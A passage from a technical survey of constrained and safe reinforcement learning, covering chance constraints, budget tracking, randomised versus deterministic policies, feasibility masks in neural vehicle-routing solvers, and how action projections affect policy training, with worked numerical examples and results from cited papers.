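| No violation ever | P(c₁ + … + c_T = 0) = 1 |
| Bound per step | P(cₜ = 1), given the current state and action, is at most ε for every t |
| Bound on the average rate | E[c₁ + … + c_T] / T ≤ ε |
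| Bound on the whole run | P(c₁ + … + c_T = 0) ≥ 1 − ε |

A feasibility check usually enforces the bound at each step, while Lagrangian training targets the average. An example with four robots that each make 50 moves, and continue after touching a shelf, shows how far these requirements differ at ε = 5%.

| Behaviour | No violation ever | Per step | Average rate | Whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
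| Never touches a shelf | met | met | met | met |
| Has a 1% risk at every move | failed | met (1%) | met (1%) | failed (39.5%) |
| Starts 4% of runs with a steering fault and then touches a shelf at every move | failed | failed (100%) | met (4%) | met (4%) |
| Scrapes the same shelf once in every run | failed | failed (100%) | met (2%) | failed (100%) |

Neither the bound per step nor the bound on the whole run implies the other. The robot with a 1% risk at every move satisfies only the bound per step. The robot with the occasional fault satisfies only the bound on the whole run, because once the fault has occurred, the risk at the next move is 100%. The average rate is the weakest of the four, and even the robot that scrapes a shelf every time satisfies it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a guarantee for the whole trajectory more suitable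 where safety is critical.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes three versions of the strictest requirement, all of which must hold with certainty even during training: the system avoids a set of unsafe states, it respects a limit at every step, or its total cost does not exceed a threshold. Wachi and colleagues write the third as P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ ξ) = 1, where each cost cₜ can be any number between 0 and 1. This version allows small violations as long as no run accumulates more than ξ.

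A constraint on the average violation rate can limit the risk over a whole run if the designer makes it strict enough. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so keeping that number below ε is enough. For 50 steps, this means an average rate of 0.1%, the same as the union bound gives. However, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that limiting the expected number of violations is not equivalent to limiting the probability of any violation. The robot with the steering fault has violations in only 4% of its runs, which is within the 5% limit, but it has an expected 0.04 × 50 = 2 violations per run, 40 times the permitted 0.05. The two constraints are equivalent only if the first violation ends the run.

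An expected rate is also different from the rate that actually occurs. Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, study a program that sends each user request to one of several language models with different prices. They require that at least a given share of the responses satisfy the user, with probability 95%. If the share is 80%, a router with a true success rate of exactly 80% falls short in about half of all runs. It has to aim higher by roughly

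1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / T)

which is 2.1 percentage points for 1,000 requests and 6.6 for 100. In their simulations, a router constrained only in expectation failed the requirement. When they removed the safety margin from their own router, almost none of its runs met the target.

### Carrying the remaining budget

When a bound applies to the risk of a whole run, how much risk is acceptable now depends on what the policy will do later. In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) say this is why such problems are difficult to solve. They derive a condition that a planner can apply to each history of states separately and that still guarantees the bound for the whole run. With it, they solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes.

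If the limit applies to a total cost, the decision also depends on the past. Two robots in the same place may need different actions if one has already used up most of its allowance. The state must therefore include the remaining budget. *Saute RL* does this for a limit that every run must respect. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, do it for a limit that a small share δ of runs may exceed:

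P(Σ γᵗc(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

The remaining budget can take infinitely many values, so the method rounds it to a grid. Suppose d = 1, γ = 0.9, and the designer chooses a grid width of 0.01.

1. **Cut off the run.** The program stops counting at a step H after which the discounted cost cannot exceed a small allowance. For an allowance of 0.1, their formula gives H = 47.
2. **Round the budget down.** The remaining 0.9 becomes 90 units.
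3. **Round every charge up.** An action with a cost of 0.325 at the start uses 33 units. Five steps later, discounting reduces the same cost to 0.192, which uses 20 units and leaves 37.
4. **Record a failure** if the budget falls below zero before step H.

This rounding cannot underestimate the risk. If the budget never falls below zero, the charges add up to at most 90 units, so the true discounted cost up to step H is at most 0.9. The rest of the run adds at most 0.1, which keeps the total within d = 1. Every run that breaks the original limit therefore also fails the rounded test.

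The program can now calculate the risk of a given policy backwards from step H. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability of a failure from state s with b units left at step t. At step H, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, t + 1)

where a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget after its charge. This resembles the calculation behind a probabilistic shield, except that it follows the policy's own actions and keeps track of the budget.

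To estimate the transition probabilities, Lu and Yi sample each combination of state and action n times and form a set of all distributions that are close enough to the observed frequencies. Like a robust shield, the program uses the distribution in this set that gives the highest risk at every step of the calculation. It accepts a policy only if the resulting figure, the certificate, is at most δ. Then

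true risk ≤ rounded risk ≤ certificate ≤ δ

An accepted policy therefore satisfies the original constraint if each true distribution lies in its set, which happens with a probability the designer chooses in advance.

This condition covers all policies at once, including any that the program selects after seeing the data. In *On the Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Yi, Lu and Wu describe an earlier method that simulates every deterministic policy separately and discards those that appear too risky. Even 20 states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion such policies, and one that is too risky could pass by luck.

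The certificate can still reject acceptable policies. In the example, rounding can waste up to 0.01 at each of 47 steps, so a policy whose total cost often ends between 0.43 and 1 may fail the test. A finer grid reduces this loss but makes the table larger. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state, a known limit on how many states can follow each action, and a planner that finds the best certified policy. Lu and Yi assume such a planner, although they show that the exact planning problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

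The guarantee is weaker for randomised policies trained on sampled runs. The program trains a candidate and then tests it on new runs. With a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the test requires about 3,000 runs. If δ is 15%, the program accepts the candidate when at most 12.5% of those runs exceed the budget, and otherwise reports that the question is unresolved.

In their main experiment, a policy controls a battery in a simulated power network with 14 nodes. Total line overload may exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. The comparison method limits the expected overload to 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which guarantees this but is stricter than necessary. With 5,000 samples per combination of state and action, the certificate method found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials, with a reward of 4.464. The comparison method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even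 with exact knowledge of the network, its best reward was 4.455. The certificate method thus needed far less data, but its reward was only 0.2% higher.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The van policy that takes nine customers on a third of its routes was better than any fixed choice under a limit on the average overflow rate. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) criticise classical shields with an even simpler example. A policy chooses once between actions a₀ and a₁, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy takes each action with probability 0.5, which gives an expected reward and an expected cost of 0.5. These figures fit a case where a₀ has a reward and a cost of 1, and a₁ has neither. A classical shield blocks a₀ because its cost is above the limit, and so loses all the reward. A method that keeps every run within the limit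 also loses all the reward.

Their method, ProSh, applies the shield to the probabilities rather than to the chosen action. The state carries a budget for expected future cost, and a neural network estimates the lowest cost that can follow each action. Suppose the policy wants to take a₀ with probability 0.8. The expected cost would be 0.8, so the shield mixes the proposal with the safest action, a₁. It gives the safest action a weight of

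(0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0) = 0.375

and the original proposal the remaining 0.625. The probability of a₀ falls to 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which just meets the limit.

ProSh's guarantee covers only the expected cost and depends on the network's accuracy. If the network's largest error is Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20. The proof that the shield does not exclude the best policy applies only to deterministic environments. In six simulated robot tasks, each with three training runs, ProSh kept its average cost below or close to the limit, while most other methods exceeded it. The version of *Saute RL* in the comparison was also safe, but it earned very little reward in the two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal between hazards.

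Shen and colleagues prove a more general result for their bound on the next T steps. Under mild continuity assumptions, some optimal policy needs at most two candidate actions in each state and a biased coin to choose between them. They call this a flipping-based policy. Suppose the limit is a 95% chance of staying safe and three actions are available:

| Action | Reward | Chance of staying safe |
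| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 99% |
| B | 14 | 96% |
| C | 20 | 90% |

The best permitted single action is B, with a reward of 14. Taking B with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6 gives exactly 95% safety and an average reward of 15. Mixing A and C gives only 14.4. On a plot of reward against safety, every mixture lies within the triangle formed by the three actions. The best permitted mixture lies on an edge of that triangle, so it needs at most two actions.

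A single limit on expected cost requires even less randomness. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) cites a proof that, if reward and cost have the same discount factor, an optimal policy needs only one more action than a deterministic policy, so it has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

### The objection from the single case

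*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that changes lanes at random. In the example with three actions, a sixth of the runs use action C and have a 10% risk, twice the limit. Every run has the same 5% risk before the coin toss, which is a possible defence of randomisation, but the operator could see the result and stop a run with a 10% risk. Safer runs on other days don't protect someone standing in the robot's path. If the limit is meant to protect each person on each occasion, it should apply after the toss, and then B is the best choice.

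Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder to solve. The same paper reports that finding the best such policy is NP-hard for most common constraints, including limits on expected cost and chance constraints, but it gives an efficient approximation method for a broad class of them. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety-critical robots naturally call for a policy that is both deterministic and the best permitted one from every state. They find that requiring both properties can make learning unstable, and they add further constraints to prevent this.

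*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses another approach, which is to train a randomised policy and switch off the randomness before deployment. This is reasonable when the randomness only served exploration. If the policy needs the randomness to meet the limit, the designer has to measure the risk again, because a policy that took a dangerous action with probability 0.6 could now take it every time.

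An experiment with a simulated warehouse robot shows both the benefit and the drawback of mixing. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) plan the robot's route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. The robot can either drive through a zone where people pick goods, with a 16% risk of contact, or take a long detour. Contact ends the episode, so the share of episodes with contact is the risk over the whole run.

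Dijkstra's algorithm adds up the costs of the moves along a route, but their probabilities of avoiding contact multiply. The researchers therefore add λ × (−log(1 − p)) to the cost of each move, where p is its estimated risk of contact. For example, the probability of avoiding contact on two moves with a 16% risk each is 0.84² ≈ 0.71, and their logarithmic terms add up to about −log 0.71. After each episode, the program adjusts λ as in Lagrangian training.

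Without a limit, the robot had contact in 30.7% of episodes. Budgets from 30% down to 2% were each tested on ten versions of the warehouse with different driving costs. The average contact rate stayed within every budget, at 26.8% for the loosest and 1.1% for the strictest. The average cost of a trip rose from 22.41 to 33.99. But at intermediate budgets, the rate in individual warehouses could exceed the limit because λ oscillates.

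At budgets of 20% and 10%, the learner had a lower expected cost than the best single deterministic policy the researchers found (for example, 25.49 against 29.35). They explain that no deterministic route has a contact rate near 15%, so a fixed policy has to take a much longer, safer route, while the learner alternates between two routes from one episode to the next. However, they found the fixed policy by varying a multiplier, a search that can miss deterministic policies, as it did with the van and the two villagers, so the true advantage of mixing may be smaller. In each episode, the robot also either drives through the picking zone or goes around it, so the people there never face the average risk.

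## Feasibility checks in learned vehicle routing

A learned routing policy chooses one stop at a time, so a feasibility check has to evaluate each stop before the rest of the route is chosen. This is easy for a capacity limit. With delivery deadlines, a stop can satisfy every limit and still make the route impossible to complete, and checking for this can be about as hard as planning the route itself.

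### How the policy builds a route

Most of these policies have two parts. An encoder runs once per problem and converts each customer's position, demand and deadline into a vector. A decoder then runs once per stop. It summarises the current situation, such as the last stop, the remaining capacity and the time, in another vector and compares this with the vector of each customer. In the version that Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, use, the probability of choosing customer i is

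pᵢ = softmax(ζ tanh(uᵢ) + ξᵢ)

Here uᵢ measures how well customer i matches the current situation, ζ is a constant, and ξᵢ is the mask, which is 0 for a permitted customer and −∞ for a forbidden one. The tanh function keeps the first term between −ζ and ζ. *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Pham and colleagues, 2016) uses ζ = 10. At that value, one permitted customer can be at most e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely to be chosen as another, so only the mask can reduce a customer's probability to zero. Policies described as "without a mask" usually still mask customers they have already visited.

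In most of the tests below, the program rotates and mirrors the map to get eight versions of each problem, builds a route for each, and keeps the shortest valid one. Studies therefore report two violation rates: the share of routes that are invalid, and the share of problems for which all eight routes are invalid.

A capacity mask needs only one comparison per customer. The program subtracts each delivery from the van's remaining capacity and masks every customer whose demand exceeds what is left. If demand is random, it can use the deterministic equivalent instead. The mask is also complete, meaning that every choice it allows leaves at least one valid plan, because the van can always return to the depot and start another route with a full load, and no order exceeds the van's full capacity.

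This argument requires an unlimited number of routes. Suppose a company has two vans that each hold 10 units and make one trip, and customers order 6, 6, 4 and 4 units. The mask lets the policy put both orders of 4 on the first van, but the second van then cannot carry both orders of 6. With a fixed fleet, deciding whether the remaining orders still fit is the bin-packing problem, which is NP-hard.

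### A legal stop with no legal route after it

Suppose one van leaves the depot at 9:00 and must reach three customers before their deadlines. Unloading takes no time. Driving times are in minutes.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| A | – | 20 | 30 |
| B | 20 | – | 25 |
| C | 30 | 25 | – |
| Deadline | 9:35 | 10:20 | 9:55 |

A simple mask checks only whether the van can reach the next customer in time, so at 9:00 it accepts all three. But only one order meets every deadline: A at 9:20, C at 9:50 and B at 10:15.

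B is the nearest customer, so a policy trained to keep routes short may well start there, at 9:10. From B, the van can reach A at 9:30 or C at 9:35, both in time. But if it goes to A next, it reaches C at 10:00, five minutes late, and if it goes to C next, it reaches A at 10:05, half an hour late.

A better mask looks one stop further ahead and rejects a customer if going there would put any other customer out of reach. This rules out starting with C, because the van would then get to A at 9:50 at the earliest. It does not rule out starting with B, because the van could still reach either A or C in time, though not both.

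| First stop | Next-stop mask | Mask with one stop of look-ahead | Valid route remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | accept | accept | yes |
| B | accept | accept | no |
| C | accept | reject | no |

An exact mask has to determine whether at least one order of the remaining customers meets all the deadlines. Ten customers have 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Search algorithms can avoid checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard, as Bi and colleagues (2024) note.

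They add that the difficulty is less severe with several vans. If the first van cannot reach C in time, a second can leave the depot at 9:00 and arrive at 9:20. A next-stop mask is then nearly as reliable for deadlines as it is for capacity. The hard case is the travelling salesman problem with time windows, in which a single vehicle must visit every customer.

POMO, a widely used training method, can cause missed deadlines because it obtains varied routes by starting one at each customer. In the example, this would force two of the three routes to miss a deadline. On easy problems with 50 customers, Bi and colleagues found about 51% of cases infeasible with these forced starts and 1.75% without them.

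### Penalties and looking ahead

Bello and colleagues note that Hopfield and Tank's 1985 neural network for the travelling salesman problem already penalised invalid routes, but was sensitive to its settings and starting values. Their own policy used a mask to avoid visiting a city twice. They recognised that a mask would not work for time windows, because the program would have to search each branch to determine whether it led to a valid route. They suggested penalising invalid routes in training, then discarding any that the trained policy still produced and sampling again. They also considered adding a mask for choices that are easy to identify as infeasible. They left the experiments to future work.

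In the three-customer example, the valid route takes 85 minutes, including the return to the depot. The route B, A, C takes 80 minutes but reaches C five minutes late. If each minute of lateness adds a penalty of ρ minutes, the invalid route has the lower total whenever ρ is below 1. In 2024, Bi and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, with an extra penalty for each late customer. At ρ = 1, an extra penalty of one minute raises the invalid route's total to 86, just above the valid route's 85. They describe the weight as a Lagrange multiplier but keep it fixed during training.

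Without the penalty, the POMO network found no valid routes, even for easy problems. With the penalty, 1.75% of its routes were invalid on easy problems with 50 customers, and 39% were invalid on hard problems of the same size, which have narrow time windows. On hard problems with 100 customers, every route was invalid even with the penalty.

Proactive infeasibility prevention (PIP) combines the penalty with the mask that looks one stop further ahead. This lowered the share of hard 100-customer problems left without a valid route from 100% to 16.3%. Looking one more stop ahead lowered the share only to 12.9% and raised the time to solve 10,000 problems from 48 seconds to 35 minutes. Each additional stop of lookahead multiplies the number of comparisons by roughly the number of customers left.

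Computing the mask also slows down training. A variant called PIP-D trains a second decoder to predict the mask and updates this decoder only occasionally, which made training 5.8 times as fast with 100 customers. It also left fewer of the hard problems without a valid route (6.5%).

A policy trained with the look-ahead mask still needs it after training. Without the mask, 77% of its routes were invalid on medium problems with 50 customers, compared with 15% for a policy trained with the penalty alone. The policy trained with the mask had presumably learned to rely on it to avoid dead ends.

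Conventional search can solve nearly all of these problems given enough time. LKH-3, an established routing program, failed on only 0.07% of the hard 100-customer problems when given about three minutes for each. Limited to 0.9 seconds, the time PIP takes for a single problem, it failed on 97%.

### Backtracking from dead ends

PIP cannot undo a choice. Once the van in the example is at B, the look-ahead mask rejects both A and C, but it is too late to start elsewhere. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *LMask*, let the program go back:

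1. List the unvisited customers that pass a quick look-ahead.
2. If the list has at least one customer, let the policy choose from it and continue from there.
3. If the list is empty, return to the previous stop, delete the choice that led to the dead end from that stop's list, and try again.
4. If the list is empty and the program has used up its backtracking budget, allow all unvisited customers, so that the program can complete a route even if it is late.

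Suppose the policy starts with B and the program tests only the next stop. The program tries A and finds C out of reach, tries C and finds A out of reach, then returns to the depot and deletes B, making three backtracks in total. PIP's look-ahead immediately leaves no stops to try after B, so the program backtracks only once.

If the budget runs out while the van is at B, the program completes one of the late routes. In training, the policy then receives a penalty proportional to the lateness. The time windows are therefore hard limits until the budget runs out and soft limits afterwards. Li and colleagues use a smaller budget in training than in operation because an untrained policy would spend a lot of time backtracking.

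With an unlimited budget, the program provably always finds a valid route if one exists, and every valid route has a positive probability. The underlying problem is still as hard, because the number of backtracks can grow exponentially with the number of customers. In practice, the policy avoided most dead ends. The table shows results for hard problems, where "failed" means none of the eight routes was valid. The gap is the extra route length compared with the best conventional solver in the same study.

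| Method | 50 customers: failed | 50 customers: gap | 100 customers: failed | 100 customers: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | 35.3% | 1.61% | 100% | – |
| PIP | 2.9% | 0.18% | 16.7% | 0.37% |
| PIP-D | 3.0% | 0.27% | 6.6% | 0.32% |
| LMask | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

The first row comes from the 2024 paper and the others from Li and colleagues, who reran PIP on their own machine. On that machine, LMask took 18 seconds on the full set of 100-customer problems and PIP took 28. The gaps cover only problems that both the method and the reference solver solved, so PIP's 0.37% gap excludes the sixth of the problems it failed to solve.

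These gaps are small partly because narrow time windows leave few valid visiting orders. On easy problems with 100 customers, where nearly every method finds a valid route, LMask's routes were 3.1% longer than the reference.

Backtracking works only with a policy that makes good choices. When Li and colleagues tested two simple construction rules with backtracking, the rules failed in at least 99.8% of the hard 50-customer problems. LMask also did well on a problem in which a ship must call at 100 ports and its load on arrival must not exceed each port's limit. On the hard version, LMask failed in 0.26% of cases and had a gap of 4.3%, while PIP failed in 21.7% and had a gap of 12.9%.

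### Training without the mask

Another option is to let the policy build an invalid route and then repair it, as Construct-and-Refine (CaR) does in the 2026 paper by Bi and colleagues. A first policy builds complete routes and incurs a penalty for violations. A second policy then makes a few changes, such as removing a customer and reinserting it elsewhere. In the three-customer example, one such change turns the late route B, A, C into the valid route A, C, B. Whenever a repair improves a route, the first policy also learns from the result.

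With 20 repair steps, CaR found valid routes for practically all the hard 50-customer problems, with a gap of 0.005%. The two policies have to train together. When the researchers combined an existing PIP policy with a separately trained repair policy, 2.59% of the problems still had no valid route, hardly better than the 2.67% for PIP alone. With 100 customers, they used wider time windows than earlier studies, and 0.02% of problems remained unsolved. A version trained on these wider windows failed on 3.5% of problems with the original, narrower windows.

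The same paper questions whether a mask should be used in training, even if it is easy to compute. The researchers trained POMO policies with and without a mask on two problems. One had only a capacity limit, and the other also had time windows, a maximum route length, and backhauls, where a fifth of the customers send goods back to the depot. Both problems allow several routes, so a mask for the next stop takes little computation.

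| Problem | Gap with mask | Gap without mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity only, 50 customers | 0.86% | 0.92% |
| Four constraints, 50 customers | 9.17% | 2.31% |
| Four constraints, 100 customers | 7.00% | −1.65% |

On the capacity problem, removing the mask made the routes slightly longer, but the policy still found a valid plan for every test problem, so it had learned this simple limit well. With four constraints, removing the mask made the plans much shorter, reducing the gap from 9.17% to 2.31%. That reduction is far larger than the differences between the masked policies in the study, which all had gaps of around 9% unless they ran an additional search.

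For the four constraints, the gap is measured against OR-Tools, a general-purpose solver from Google that was given several minutes per problem. The negative gap therefore means that the plans were better than those OR-Tools found, which may not be optimal. On the capacity problem with 100 customers, OR-Tools was 2.75% worse than a specialised solver.

Bi and colleagues attribute the result to the number of choices the mask removes. With four constraints, it excluded more than 60% of the customers. The masked policy's training loss levelled off after about 2,000 of 5,000 rounds, while the unmasked policy learned more slowly and ended up with better plans. If the mask excludes only stops that would break a limit, every valid plan remains available, including the best one, so the harm must come from what the policy learns in training. But the experiment removed the mask and added penalties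 at the same time, so it does not show how a policy with both a mask and penalties would have performed.

Without the mask, about 3% of the plans were invalid. The program therefore applies the mask again at the end and reconstructs plans with it, so that all the final plans are valid. The results of each stage for CaR, with removal and reinsertion as the repair step, were:

| Stage | 50 customers: gap | 50 customers: invalid | 100 customers: gap | 100 customers: invalid |
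| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction without mask | 2.24% | 2.6% | −1.72% | 3.1% |
| After repair | 0.22% | 1.1% | −2.89% | 1.9% |
| After reconstruction with mask | 0.46% | 0% | −2.45% | 0% |

The guarantee increased plan length by less than half a percentage point. Some of this increase may not be real, because the averages for the earlier stages leave out problems without a valid plan, which are probably harder.

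For problems of this kind, a designer can thus leave the mask out of training and still enforce the limits in operation. Penalties and repairs did not reliably replace the final mask. A policy that only improves existing plans, adapted with the same penalties, still had no valid plan for 39% of the 100-customer problems after 5,000 steps. The final reconstruction also requires a complete mask. No program can quickly compute one for a single van with time windows, so CaR's remaining failures there have no equally simple remedy.

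### When demand or travel times are uncertain

All the routing results so far assume that travel times and customers' orders are known. Suppose each drive in the three-customer example has a standard deviation of 4 minutes and the delays are independent and normally distributed. In the only valid visiting order, the van is scheduled to reach C and B five minutes before their deadlines. It has a 19% chance of being late at C and a 24% chance of being late at B. Every other visiting order is more likely than not to miss a deadline. If the chance of lateness is limited to 5%, no visiting order is feasible, although the deterministic problem has a solution. The company would have to use a second van or renegotiate a deadline.

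Container shipping planners have to assign containers to parts of a ship before knowing how much cargo will be waiting at later ports. *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (van Twiller, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy trained for this task. Because the decisions are quantities, the program can use projection, which replaces an unacceptable plan with the nearest acceptable one. For example, if the policy proposes 70 containers for the front of a ship and 50 for the back, but the total limit is 100, projection changes the plan to 60 and 40. The method handles linear inequality constraints like this one, which change with the state of the ship, and corrects the training gradient for the effect of the projection.

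Uncertain demand affects both this policy's input and its reward, which reflects revenue and costs over the voyage. The projection enforces the constraints for the current state but does not bound the probability of a later violation. Van Twiller and colleagues report that the policy finds feasible plans, including under changed demand distributions and with longer planning horizons. They also report that it outperforms both constrained reinforcement learning and stochastic programming, which optimises a plan against a set of possible demands.

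A chance constraint can also be part of the mask. In *N(CO)2*, Saeed, Zuzuárregui and Carpin study stochastic orienteering, in which a robot collects measurements in a field and has to reach its destination before its energy runs out. Each location has a value, and the energy needed for each leg is random. The aim is to collect as much value as possible while keeping the probability of exceeding the energy budget below a limit, such as 10%.

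The program tracks 100 simulated robots, each with its own remaining energy. When the policy proposes a location, the program samples the energy each robot would need to go there and then straight to the destination. If more than 10 of the 100 would run out, the program masks the location and the policy chooses again. Because the test includes the final leg, the robot can always stop visiting locations and head for the destination at an acceptable estimated risk. This makes the problem easier than routing with time windows, where the van must visit every customer.

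Uncertainty enters the reward as well. If R is the value collected, F the estimated probability of running out and ε the limit, the training score is

R × (1 − max(0, F − ε))

Under a 10% risk limit, a path with a value of 20 and a risk of 15% scores 20 × 0.95 = 19. The penalty is mild, because a path that exceeds the limit by five percentage points needs only about 5% more value to compensate. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that a risky path with a much higher value could still score highest, but they expect the feasibility mask to prevent most such paths.

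They tested the policy on six standard maps with limits of 10% and 5%, after briefly tuning it to each map. They compared it with a simple rule that uses the same mask and picks the location with the highest value per unit of energy, and with a mixed-integer program, a conventional optimisation method, that ran for 10 to 20 minutes. The table shows the value collected and the failure rate on three of the maps under the 10% limit.

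| Locations | Simple rule with mask | Learned policy with mask | Mixed-integer program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 12.8 (9%) | 16.4 (8%) | 16.6 (10%) |
| 150 | 35.4 (6%) | 42.2 (8%) | 43.1 (16%) |
| 280 | 63.2 (10%) | 79.4 (9%) | 62.3 (9%) |

The simple rule and the learned policy had similar failure rates in all twelve tests, and neither rate ever exceeded the limit by more than one percentage point. The learned policy collected 19% to 46% more value. This suggests that the mask controlled the risk and that learning improved the choice among permitted locations.

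The mixed-integer program exceeded the limit in nine of the twelve tests, even though the researchers had given it a stricter limit to compensate for its errors. It collected more value than the learned policy in six tests, but it exceeded the limit in five of those, so part of its advantage came from taking more risk.

The mask needs enough samples to work. With 100 to 250 samples per leg, the true failure rate was close to the limit, but with far fewer samples it was well above the limit. The check and the evaluation also drew energy use from the same known distribution. The failure rates therefore include sampling error, but not the error that would arise if the ground were softer than modeled and took more energy to drive on.

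## How a check changes what the policy learns

A feasibility check that runs during training affects which actions the policy tries and which results it learns from, so the policy may never learn the limit. As the routing experiments showed, a policy trained with a look-ahead mask can do worse when the mask is removed than a policy trained with penalties alone.

### Three places for the same check

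Suppose a robot's thrust command must not exceed 1.0, and a projection lowers any larger command to 1.0. A designer can connect this check to the policy in three ways.

The first option is to add the check only at deployment. The policy trains without the check, so its plans don't allow for corrections. Suppose a van that can serve at most eight customers already has seven. It can next visit either a nearby customer, which would save 5 km, or the first of two neighbours in a remote village. Serving both neighbours would save 21 km, so the policy sends the van to the village. The check then rejects the second neighbour, and the trip saves only 1 km. In moving systems, the policy can keep proposing the same rejected action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which this made the system oscillate between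 the policy's commands and the check's.

A check can also be part of the environment during training. If the policy proposes 1.3 and the check projects it to 1.0, the training algorithm records 1.3 with the reward and next state that 1.0 produced. The algorithm needs no changes, because the projection is part of how the robot responds to commands, like friction.

Finally, the designer can build the check into the policy by making the projection the last layer of the network. The policy's output is then 1.0, and the algorithm calculates how changing the network's weights would change the executed command.

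*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the last two arrangements. It proves that the best achievable return is the same in both if the set of accepted actions is convex, which makes the nearest accepted action unique. In both, the observation leads to a proposed action, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the environment, but this affects how training searches for the best policy.

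### Action aliasing

Projection maps many rejected actions to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the robot's reward is −(a − 0.6)², where a is the executed thrust, the best command is 0.6.

| Proposed thrust | Executed thrust | Reward | Reward minus squared correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
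| 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.16 | −1.16 |

If the policy proposes 1.3, moving to 1.2 or 1.4 does not change the reward. Training by small improvements therefore does not lower the command, although 0.6 would be better. A fallback controller causes the same problem for a whole region of actions, because it substitutes one command for everything the check rejects.

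The effect on training depends on whether the check is part of the environment. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward that follows an action, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. If the check is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the same value to actions of 1.1, 1.3 and 2.0, which are all beyond the limit. Its slope there is zero, so it gives no direction for adjusting the policy. A real critic is approximate and may still have some slope beyond the limit. Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic can therefore make the problem less severe.

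If the check is part of the policy, the critic only evaluates executed actions, and the gradient for a policy without randomness is a product of three factors:

(effect of the weights on the proposal) × (effect of the proposal on the executed action) × (effect of the executed action on expected reward)

The middle factor is the derivative of the projection. For a robot with two thrusters, it is a 2 × 2 matrix. Suppose the first command is above its limit and the second is not. Changing the first proposal then has no effect on the executed action, while changing the second has its full effect:

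0 0
0 1

If the expected reward has slopes of −2 and −3 in the two executed commands, both commands should decrease to raise the reward. Multiplying these slopes by the matrix gives 0 and −3, so training lowers only the second command. If both commands are above their limits, every entry of the matrix is zero and the policy does not learn from this state. The zeros come from the geometry of the projection, so errors in the critic cannot restore learning.

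Policies that vary their commands randomly avoid this product, because their training makes a proposal more probable when its result was better than expected, which doesn't require the derivative of the projection. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements lead to identical updates for one family of such algorithms, whose critic evaluates states rather than actions. Aliasing still occurs, because 1.1 and 1.3 get equal credit. The policy can improve if it sometimes proposes a command below 1.0, which a policy that nearly always proposes 2.0 rarely does.

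Penalizing corrections can have a large effect on what a policy learns. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, a policy trained with A2C ended with an average return of −177, and the check corrected it 170 times per run. With a suitable penalty for corrections, the average return rose to −25 and the check intervened about once every two runs.

### Penalties for interventions

When the check is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1 (last column of the table), the score now rises as the proposal falls from 2.0 towards 1.0. At 1.0 the slope of the penalty is zero, so getting from there to 0.6 depends on random variation in the commands or on a critic that smooths the bend at the limit.

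This remedy does not work when the check is part of a policy without randomness, because the zeros in the matrix remain whatever the reward is. Two alternatives bypass the projection:

- **A direct loss.** The algorithm adds the squared correction to the quantity that it minimises when it updates the policy. This moves proposals to the edge of the accepted set but no further, and it ignores corrections at later steps.
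- **A penalty critic.** A second critic estimates the sum of present and future corrections that follow a proposal. It can favour an action well inside the accepted set if that avoids corrections later. Markgraf and colleagues introduce this method.

Both remedies were tested on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm that trains policies without randomness. The table shows average returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it gives the result with the best of four penalty weights, which makes the remedies look slightly better than they would with a weight chosen in advance.

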